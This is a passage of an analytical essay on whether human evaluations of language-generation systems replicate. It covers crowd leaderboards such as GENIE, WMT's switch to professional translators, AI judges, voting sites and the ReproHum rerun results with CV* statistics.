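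Exact replication may be too much to expect of either crowdsourcing or a laboratory. A ranking that held only for the people on MTurk in 2016 would be of little use to anyone choosing a system, even if MTurk were still open.

### Can researchers share the task as files?

A crowdsourcing task is a web page, so it is easy to copy. *LEGOEval* (2021) presents a Python toolkit for building dialogue evaluations from reusable parts, such as a chat window, an instruction page and a survey. Its developers used it to reproduce earlier experiments.

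Many researchers don't share enough detail for others to rerun their studies. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a review of 478 questions put to raters. For 65% of them, the papers did not give the exact wording. In *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) examined 171 experiments. They drew up a checklist covering recruitment, task design, pay and quality control, because any unreported choice could change the result of a rerun.

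Laboratories can share files too, and telephone engineers have long written standards for running the same test in different places. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020) ran an ITU-T laboratory test of speech quality online. For 12 standard types of damage to a recording, the online and laboratory averages correlated at 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the question. But on the question about the speech itself, the scores typically differed by about 0.7 points. As in the earlier speech tests, the order of the recordings matched better than the scores did.

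If every team includes the same few reference items in its test, researchers can detect a general shift in the scores and correct for it. Text benchmarks could do this by including some old outputs in each new round of ratings.

The help that people receive in a laboratory is harder to share. Iskender's laboratory participants could ask an instructor questions, and Celikyilmaz and colleagues warn that people who take part in person may adjust their answers to what they think the researchers want. A second laboratory would have a different instructor, who would give different hints. Crowd workers see little beyond the files, so another team can copy their instructions more exactly.

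### GENIE, a standing crowd leaderboard

Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, put most of the argument into practice. GENIE was a set of public leaderboards for translation, summarisation, question answering and commonsense reasoning. A team could upload its system's outputs at any time, and the software posted a sample of them to MTurk with fixed instructions, collected the ratings and added the system to the ranking. By publication, GENIE had ranked about 50 submissions from ten research groups.

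Workers rated each output separately on a five-point scale, so adding a new system didn't require rating the old ones again. They saw the same random sample of items for every system, and the tasks always went online on a weekday at 10 a.m. Pacific time. A submission cost about $600 for 800 short items or $350 for 300 longer ones, with workers paid more than $15 an hour.

A few workers started well and then began to answer arbitrarily, but in early trials they had completed up to half of the tasks. Khashabi and colleagues therefore made one item in ten a test question. Half of these showed a good human-written answer, and the rest showed a good answer to a different question, which looked right at a glance but was almost never correct.

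Only one person rated each item, so the software could not compare workers with one another. Its model gave each worker a fixed chance of answering a test question correctly and divided workers into a careful group and a careless one. From the test results, it estimated each group's accuracy and each worker's probability of being careless, and it flagged anyone for whom that probability reached 99%.

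In simulations, this method never flagged a careful worker.

| Test questions answered | Careless workers detected |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 15% |
| 5 to 14 | 77% |
| 15 or more | 100% |

A worker sees 15 test questions only after rating about 150 items, so the method catches the careless workers who do the most damage but misses many who rate only a few items. Because the test questions have clear answers, it is also unlikely to exclude people for unusual tastes. However, the simulation made careless workers easy to identify, because they got at most half of the test questions right, while careful workers got at least 95% right and nobody scored in between. In a real evaluation of 24 translation systems, the researchers removed five of 88 workers after reviewing their test results.

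GENIE probably overstates its precision. Khashabi and colleagues put the standard error below 1.77 percentage points for 800 items and 2.89 for 300. These limits equal 0.5/√800 and 0.5/√300, a formula that assumes every rating is independent, but each worker rated many items. Rerunning the evaluation with different workers could therefore change the scores by more than the limits suggest.

MTurk's closure means that anyone who wants to continue the leaderboards has to find new raters. Rescoring five old translation systems on another platform would cost about $3,000 at GENIE's prices, which many research groups can afford. Rescoring is possible only because Khashabi and colleagues published the task templates.

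### CrowdRAG-25 and the choice between scores and comparisons

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, used crowdsourcing to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and writes an answer based on them. For each of 65 topics, they used three answers written by people and three by the language model GPT-4o. They paired each answer with every other answer on the same topic and repeated about a third of the pairs in reverse order, making 1,352 pairs in total. Five people answered seven questions about each pair, which produced 47,320 judgements.

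The 420 raters came from Prolific. All spoke English as their main language, lived in a country where it is an official language, and had at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%. The judgements cost $3,673, including a pilot study and fees. The data and code are public. Another team could repeat the study from this description.

Average agreement was low at first, at an alpha of 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after Gienapp and colleagues used MACE to drop roughly the least reliable quarter of the raters, and to 0.48 after they also removed the pairs on which raters reached no majority for most questions. Both steps tend to raise agreement whatever the quality of the ratings. As a check, three of the researchers rated 30 of the hardest pairs and barely agreed with one another either (0.03). This suggests those answers were hard to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the crowd was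 right about the other pairs.

Gienapp and colleagues also tried GENIE's format, in which raters see one answer at a time, but alpha was only 0.21 even after they dropped unreliable raters. Comparisons gave more consistent results but are less convenient for a benchmark that keeps growing. Adding one new system to CrowdRAG-25 would require comparing its answers with the six existing answers on every topic. The 390 new pairs would cost roughly $1,000 at the study's average price, compared with $350 to $600 for a submission to GENIE.

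### Why machine translation turned to professional raters

A result can be repeatable and wrong, because a second crowd may overlook the same errors as the first.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition that ranks translation systems by human evaluation. In 2020, crowd workers scored translations into English on a scale from 0 to 100, while a mix of researchers and translators scored translations out of English. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate outputs from that competition.

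Six translators marked every error they found, up to five per segment. They used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which most major errors count as 5 points and most minor ones as 1. A separate group of six translators gave each segment a score from 0 to 6, and so did a new group of crowd workers. The table shows how some of the ten sources of Chinese-to-English translations ranked.

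| Source | WMT crowd, 0 to 100 | New crowd, 0 to 6 | Translators, 0 to 6 | Translators, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The WMT crowd put human translation B last of the nine sources it rated. Both groups of translators put the two human translations first.

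These rankings weaken the argument from replicability, because the professional translators' rankings were more repeatable than the crowds'. The two groups of translators, twelve people in all, had no members in common and used different methods, yet they ranked all ten sources in the same order, apart from one tie. The rankings from the two crowds, of 115 and 70 people, had a rank correlation of about −0.4 on the nine sources they shared. Some of the disagreement between the crowds is due to chance, because several systems were close in quality and the crowds gave one rating or fewer per segment, while the translators gave three. The WMT crowd also compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original.

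Freitag and colleagues blame "WMT crowd workers" in their summary, but researchers and translators produced the English-to-German ratings. The professionals changed that ranking too, moving one human translation from tenth place to third, so crowdsourcing was not the only problem. The new crowd using the 0-to-6 scale ranked two of the three human translations into German first and second, which was closer to the professionals' ranking than WMT's was.

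GENIE's translation leaderboard may have had the same weakness. Its workers scored the two best German-to-English systems at 75.7 and 75.2 and the human translations at 75.2, all with margins of error of about 2 points. The systems may have been as good as the human translators, or the workers may have missed the differences. Adding more workers of the same kind could not show which explanation was right.

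WMT has since moved to professional raters who mark errors. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that professional annotators used MQM for two language pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the others. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) explains that ESA raters mark the faulty parts of a translation and then score it from 0 to 100, but don't have to classify each error.

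For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have raters judge competing translations against one another (contrastive evaluation) and to sample translations so that every submitted system receives human ratings. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 annotators used ESA on 102,060 items from 48 systems, and no annotator supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations.

This was a move towards expertise rather than back to the laboratory. It also shows another way to make scores comparable, because each year's competition rates every system in the same campaign and no team has to assemble a matching group of raters later. But teams must wait for the next round, which Khashabi and colleagues think slows progress. Scores from different years also aren't directly comparable, because the texts and raters change.

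A benchmark that uses professionals has to describe them carefully if others are to rerun it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) repeated WMT's ESA procedure with annotators who met stricter requirements. They typically spent about two and a half minutes on a segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators, and marked 3.34 errors per segment instead of 0.65. Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, but a gap this large means a shared protocol isn't enough to make two groups' scores comparable.

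### Would an AI judge be better still?

Benchmark builders who cared only about ease of rerunning would use a language model instead of crowds or laboratories, because anyone can send the same prompt to the same model within minutes. Model judgements also cost less. In Gienapp's study, 10,556 judgements by GPT-4o cost $45, or less than half a cent each, compared with about eight cents for a human judgement.

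GPT-4o was also consistent. When the researchers asked about each quality separately, its verdicts before and after they swapped the order of the two answers matched with an alpha of at least 0.84 on five of the seven questions. But its alpha with the crowd's combined verdicts was never above 0.16, so rerunning the same model would reproduce verdicts that most of the raters didn't share. GPT-4o had also written half of the answers.

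Newer AI judges can be much better. *Beyond Prompts* reports one that matched experts at finding translation errors for about a twentieth of the cost, so it is no longer safe to object that AI judges are simply inaccurate. A better objection is that researchers knew this judge was accurate only because they could compare it with experts' annotations, and they would need new human ratings to check its accuracy on a new kind of system.

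Automatic scores can also favour systems built to do well on them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might be biased towards systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose one. It says the human ranking will replace the automatic one. Companies also retire language models, much as Amazon retired MTurk, so a model judge run on a company's servers may not be available for a later rerun.

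### Open voting sites

On sites such as LMArena, visitors type in their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. It has far more raters than any paid study, but no other team could draw the same kind of sample, because the raters are whoever happens to visit. Deriu and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of this type, the Alexa Prize, in which ordinary users rated competing chatbots over several months.

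A large number of votes makes a ranking precise without making it replicable. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. If half of the voters are programmers, A wins with 52.5% of the votes. If only a quarter are, A loses with 48.75%. With 100,000 votes, each result would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so both would look conclusive. The voters' prompts may also change, which could shift the result even if their tastes didn't.

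People on Prolific also choose which studies to join, so they aren't a random sample of the public either. But researchers who use Prolific can publish their entry requirements, quotas, pay and prompts, and another team can use them with new participants. If a voting site publishes its votes, other people can check the score calculations, but they can't repeat the vote with a new group of comparable people. To get a comparable score for a new model, a developer has to enter it on the same site.

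Voting sites have an advantage over paid studies because their visitors ask questions they care about and judge the answers for their own purposes. The site also compares new models with current ones using the same visitors, so it doesn't need to recreate an old sample. The ranking is therefore informative about what the site's present visitors like, though an outside team can't independently confirm it.

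## Do crowdsourced evaluations give the same result when repeated?

Crowdsourced evaluations are easy to repeat, but that is a reason to use them only if the results hold up. The best evidence comes from ReproHum, a British-funded project in which research groups around the world repeated published human evaluations of language systems. Some of the original evaluations used crowd workers, and others used a few people recruited in other ways.

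### Most evaluations lack the details needed for a rerun

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, searched a leading conference and a leading journal for human evaluations from 2018 to 2022. They left out a few that would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat, that followed people over a long period, or that needed specialists such as doctors. About 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough information for a rerun. The researchers emailed the papers' authors up to three times and obtained the missing details for just 20 papers.

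In a random sample of 20 papers, the figure was also 5% (one paper). The 20 papers described 26 experiments. The total number of raters was clear for 14 of the experiments, and whether the raters had any training was clear for only one. Some papers may not mention training because there wasn't any. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found similar gaps in their larger survey.

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), ReproHum's account of its search for evaluations to repeat, reports that another team could realistically repeat 13% of the papers. Reiter, who worked on the project, writes in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023) that most authors were unable or unwilling to provide detailed information. The evaluations that were rerun came from authors who had kept their files and answered their emails. Those authors may be more careful than most, so ReproHum's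 results could make the field look better than it is.

### Errors in the original studies

According to Reiter, every experiment that the team examined closely had flaws in how the researchers had carried it out. (The paper says all but one.) They included mistakes in reporting, bugs in scripts and researchers stepping in by hand while an experiment was running. Belz and Thomson (2023), in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe several cases:

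- In a study of translation errors, the script that calculated the results had a bug. One team used a correction from the original authors and another wrote its own, and the two corrected scripts gave different counts for the original data.
- In a study of dialogue summaries, three people rated the first ten dialogues, but the researchers kept only the scores of the "most experienced" rater. They didn't explain what kind of experience they meant.
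- In a study of synthetic speech, both reruns matched the original much better if the labels of two systems were the wrong way round. Nobody knows whether they were.
- In an MTurk study of basketball reports, the researchers barred workers who failed attention checks but kept no record of what the checks were.

Researchers make these mistakes, so crowdsourcing the ratings doesn't prevent them. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define each step of an evaluation in advance and automate as much as is practical. Automation should be easier online than in a room with an instructor, because software already shows the items and records the answers.

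In 2023 the organisers tried to match every detail of each original experiment. They later decided this was infeasible, and also argued that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences. When a detail was missing, the rerun teams drafted a solution, and both teams repeating that experiment used the agreed version.

### How to measure a match

ReproHum reports its results through a series of exercises called ReproNLP, which mainly use three kinds of measure. Correlations show whether the systems' scores rise and fall together in the original and the rerun. The share of system pairs ranked the same shows how often the rerun picks the same winner when it compares two systems. CV*, the coefficient of variation corrected for small samples, shows how far apart the scores themselves are:

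CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / m

Here n is the number of results for a system, counting the original and its reruns, m is their mean, and s is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Researchers first shift the rating scale to start at 0.

For example, Yao and colleagues built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories, and people rated its readability from 1 to 5. The average was 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in a rerun. CV* takes four steps:

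1. Shift the scores to start at 0, which gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take their mean, 3.28.
3. Take their standard deviation, 0.608, and divide it by 0.798, the correction for having only two results. This gives 0.762.
4. Divide 0.762 by 3.28, then multiply by 1.125 and by 100. The result is 26.14.

With two results, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV* almost equals the difference between the scores as a percentage of their mean (0.86/3.28, or 26.2%). In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) call a CV* of up to about 10 good, about 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

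That rerun, from the University of Twente, still ranked everything in the same order as the original. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes an earlier rerun, from the University of Bucharest, that also produced the same ranking as the original.

| Source of the questions and answers | Original | Bucharest rerun | Twente rerun |
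|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| Yao's system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |
| Average CV* against the original | | 4.79 | 25.85 |

The raters at Twente were simply harsher, so much so that Yao's system scored lower there than the older system had in the original.

CV* also depends on which end of the scale is zero. If 1 had been the best score and 5 the worst, the same opinions would have given averages of 1.29 and 2.15 and a CV* of 119 instead of 26. Counts of rare errors and average ranks close to 1 therefore tend to have a high CV*, even if the raters differ only slightly.

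Rankings have a different weakness because they can match by chance. A random ordering of three systems matches the original ranking one time in six, and on average it puts half of the pairs in the same order.

### The results from 2023 to 2025

Belz and colleagues reviewed a set of reruns from before 2023. None reproduced all of the original evaluation's rankings, although some rankings on single questions matched.

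Later results are mixed. The 2025 overview lists 26 results from 18 papers, where each result covers one question, such as fluency. CV* was below 11 for nine results, between 11 and 30 for twelve, and above 30 for five.

The table shows the 15 experiments that ReproHum's partners reran for the 2024 and 2025 exercises. Where two teams reran the same experiment, the last column adds their results together.

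| What people judged | Raters per rerun | CV* | Pairs ranked as in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowdsourced originals** | | | |
| Clarity of descriptions written from data | 60 | 3.44 | 12 of 15 |
| Meaning of paraphrases, first study | 120 | 4.11 | 12 of 12 |
| Ease of reading simplified medical texts | 40 | 5.95 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning of paraphrases, second study | 180 | 6.15 | 12 of 12 |
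| Social acceptability of statements about news headlines | 42 | 10.46 | 2 of 3 |
| Fluency of text continuations | 96 and 90 | 21.99 | 4 of 8 |
| Meaning of sentences rewritten in a new style | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| **Other originals** | | | |
| Informativeness of cross-lingual summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about stories | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 | 26.87 | 6 of 6 |
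| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 28.16 | 4 of 6 |
| Overall quality of summaries of long documents | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 2 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | 55.52 | 30 of 42 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |
| Number of repetitions in descriptions written from data | 2 | 149.72 | 11 of 15 |

(The study of scientific definitions was partly crowdsourced, but each of these two experiments had only two raters, so they appear with the others.)

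The crowdsourced evaluations had much more stable scores, with a median CV* of about 6 compared with 31 for the rest. These medians are a rough guide, because CV* values based on two results aren't strictly comparable with those based on three. The crowdsourced evaluations' rankings were no more stable. Reruns kept the order of 54 of 71 pairs (76%) for the crowdsourced originals and 62 of 83 (75%) for the others. The meeting summaries supply half of the pairs in the second group, but giving each experiment equal weight changes little, with averages of 77% and 74%.

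Whether a repeated evaluation gives the same ranking depends partly on how far apart the systems are. In the study of social acceptability, the original scores were 75.3%, 74.7% and 74.7%. The rerun matched the original result for every pair except the two tied systems.

The two paraphrase studies reproduced best among the crowdsourced evaluations that were rerun twice. In both, people saw two paraphrases of a text and chose the one closer to it in meaning. Scores run from −100 for a system that lost every comparison to 100 for one that won them all. In the first study, the best system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both reruns, while the worst scored −39, −46 and −45. The middle two systems, only six points apart in the original, also kept their order in the reruns.

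### Crowdsourced results that didn't hold up

Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, reran the study of text continuations. In the original study, MTurk workers whom the research group trusted from earlier studies saw a prompt and continuations from two systems, and said which was more fluent or that they were equal. Dinkar and colleagues recruited 96 people on Prolific, with three judging each comparison. Agreement among them was low (alpha = 0.13), and the rerun confirmed only two of the four original findings about which system was better.

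Several of these comparisons were close. In the rerun, people preferred the new system to one of its rivals 42% of the time and the rival 40% of the time. When Dinkar and colleagues raised the number of raters from three to 20 on part of the data, the result of that comparison reversed. They also asked the 12 original raters of those items to repeat the task about a month later. Seven did, and the alpha between their first and second answers was only 0.46. Dinkar and colleagues suspect that the task was ambiguous. One example in the instructions showed one continuation as more fluent when the other seemed to fit the prompt at least as well.

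A second team reran the study with 90 raters and confirmed the same two findings. The two reruns agreed with each other on three of the four comparisons, and their detailed results had a rank correlation of 0.79. Neither had a meaningful positive correlation with the original. The original group of trusted workers may therefore have been unusual, although both reruns also made some of the same changes to the original study.

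Reruns can also contain errors. Dinkar and colleagues report a CV* of 0.09 for one comparison and 0.08 for another, but the scores listed beside them imply values of about 24 and 22.

The basketball reports are a more worrying case because the crowds were larger, with 206 raters in the original and 262 in the first rerun. Raters compared pairs of reports for grammar, coherence and conciseness. A simple template system came last on all three in the original and the first rerun, but first on all three in the second rerun. Its grammar scores in the three runs were −62, −23 and 17. Belz and Thomson could not explain the reversal. Raters could judge as many pairs as they liked, so a few people may have supplied much of the data in one of the runs, but the overview doesn't report whether that happened.

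### Were more raters the reason?

The clearest pattern in the 2025 overview is that evaluations with more raters had more stable scores, as expected from the formulas for averaging. Of the 14 results from studies with seven or more raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. The exception was the count of contradicted facts in basketball reports, at 84.78. A second rerun of that evaluation, with 144 people, found more contradictions than the original but fewer on average than Watson and Gkatzia's rerun.

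This pattern is weaker than it looks. One of the 13 is the study of synthetic speech, whose CV* is 14.55 if someone did swap the labels and 41.08 if not. Three more come from the comparison of basketball reports, where CV* was between 20 and 23 even though the template system went from worst to best in one rerun.

Several evaluations with two to four raters gave quite different results when repeated. In one, which used two raters to check scientific definitions for factual errors, raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions in the original and 57% in the rerun. In one rerun of the evaluation of the meeting summaries, four raters gave the human-written ones an average of 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.70 in the original and 4.60 in the other rerun.

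But some small studies gave very similar results when repeated. The lowest CV*, 1.08, came from an evaluation of cross-lingual summaries in which seven raters chose the best and worst of four summaries. In an evaluation of the fluency of definitions, every ranking stayed the same with only two raters, perhaps because the three systems' scores were far apart (3.71, 3.20 and 2.33 on a four-point scale).

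A study of dialogue summaries with only three raters also had low CV* values, from 2.83 to 9.89. However, the first rerun's fluency scores for one type of summary had a correlation of −0.73 with the original scores. Belz and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that they have never seen an excellent CV* together with terrible correlations, but this result comes close. A low CV* and a poor correlation can occur together when systems have similar scores, because small changes can then reverse their order.

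### Comparisons and short scales

Belz and colleagues also find that comparative judgements reproduce better than direct ratings, but this is weak evidence that they do so in general. The average CV* was 16.35 for comparisons and 23.06 for ratings, a difference that comes largely from two very poor results among the direct ratings. The median was lower for ratings, at about 18 compared with 20 for comparisons.

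There is still good reason to expect some benefit from comparisons, because one system's gain is another's loss, so a harsh group of raters can't lower every score as the Twente group did. But CV* can make comparisons look more reliable than they are. If everyone clicked at random in both the original and the rerun, each system would win about half the time and score close to 0 on the scale of −100 to 100. Shifting the scale to 0 to 200 would put every score close to 100, so CV* would be very low even though the rankings would be meaningless. The system the basketball researchers proposed had a CV* between 3 and 6 on all three questions, even though the rankings around it changed drastically.

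Short scales may help too. Of the nine results with a CV* below 11, seven came from questions with no more than three possible answers. But three of those seven are from the same study of dialogue summaries, and the yes/no question about factual errors had one of the highest values. The question's difficulty probably also matters. Counting repetitions or finding factual errors takes more work than choosing the clearer of two sentences, and Belz and Thomson have repeatedly found that simpler judgements have more reproducible scores.

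### What the reruns can't separate

The crowdsourced experiments' lower CV* could come entirely from their larger number of raters. All but one of them had at least 40 raters per rerun, while none of the other experiments in the table had more than seven. The evaluations were also not assigned at random to a crowd or to another group of raters.

The one exception, the study of rewritten sentences, fits that explanation because it was crowdsourced but had only six raters. It also had the highest CV* in its group. Its rerun kept the order of six of the 15 pairs of systems, fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance. The system with the best score in the original, 90 out of 100, came last in the rerun with 46. The number of raters isn't the only possible cause, however. Raters used a slider from 0 to 100, while those in the two paraphrase studies chose between two options, and five of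 the six systems had scored close together in the original, between 85 and 90.

The comparison is weak evidence about laboratory studies, because the evaluations that weren't crowdsourced mostly had only a few raters, and the overviews don't report that those raters worked in a supervised room. A laboratory study with 100 people might reproduce as well as the paraphrase studies did.

Belz and colleagues describe the 2025 exercise as likely the last in the series. A search found no final ReproHum results from 2026. Eight of the 26 results in the 2025 overview are still each based on only one rerun.

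### Can AI judges settle a disagreement?

If a rerun contradicts the original, either could be the unusual one. In 2025 Belz and colleagues began using language models as a tiebreaker, trying this on three experiments whose results had conflicted. They gave the models the same instructions as the human judges, with minor changes, and used as many models as there had been people judging each item.

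| Experiment | Match with the original | Match with the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in definitions | 3 of 3 pairs | 1 of 3 |
| Summaries of long documents | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 in the first, 0 of 1 in the second |
| Sentences rewritten in a new style | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Belz and colleagues consider the first two cases settled in favour of the original and the third undecided. They add that a rerun whose result is rejected wasn't necessarily done carelessly, because its raters may just have been an unusual sample.

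The evidence from the long documents is weak because that experiment compared only two systems, so a model that picked at random would have agreed with the original half the time. The definitions are a better test because there were three systems and the question has right answers. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' definitions, much closer to the original's 16%, 33% and 67% than to the rerun's 57%, 51% and 54%.

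The rerun's two raters agreed more often than they would have by guessing, though. On average, both found an error in 54% of the definitions and at least one did in 78%, so they gave the same answer 76% of the time, which implies a kappa of at least 0.46. They seem to have shared a stricter standard for errors than the original raters and the models applied. An AI judge can show that a group of raters is unusual, but someone still has to read the definitions to find out whether the group was wrong.

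Belz and Thomson suggest that whether results reproduce may be a better sign of a good evaluation than whether raters agree. The repeat evaluation of the definitions supports this, because its raters agreed moderately well with each other but produced a ranking quite unlike the original's.

### Repeats over time and across platforms

ReproHum's reruns often changed several things at once, including the platform. Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019), in *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*, repeated the same labelling experiments to examine the effects of time and platform separately. Under certain conditions, data quality was stable over time on one platform but differed significantly between platforms. The MTurk speech test that Lechler and colleagues repeated after several months also fits the finding of stability over time. Now that MTurk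 is closed, anyone who reruns an MTurk study has to change platforms.

More recent evidence on switching platforms is fairly reassuring, though it comes from video rather than text. Naderi and Cutler ran the same comparison test five times on MTurk and five times on Prolific, with new participants each time. The videos showed people talking, with damage such as blurring, compression or freezing. The average scores were highly correlated.

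| Runs compared | Individual clips | Types and levels of damage |
|---|---|---|
| MTurk with MTurk | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Prolific with Prolific | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MTurk with Prolific | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Random error alone would keep the correlation between platforms below 1. Given how well repeats agreed within each platform, the highest correlation to expect for individual clips is about √(0.97 × 0.95), or 0.96, which is close to the observed 0.94. For types and levels of damage, the ceiling is 0.99 and the observed correlation is 0.96, so the platforms did differ slightly.

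The conditions favoured consistent results. The damage ranged widely in severity, which raises correlations. The researchers had also already checked the MTurk workers for remote-desktop connections, and they used their redesigned control items on both platforms. A crowd with less screening might have been less consistent.

The clearest difference between the platforms was in frozen videos, which people on Prolific scored significantly lower than people on MTurk did. Naderi and Cutler don't yet know why. A system that sometimes freezes could therefore score higher than a slightly blurry one on MTurk but lower on Prolific, even if repeating the test on either platform always gave the same result.
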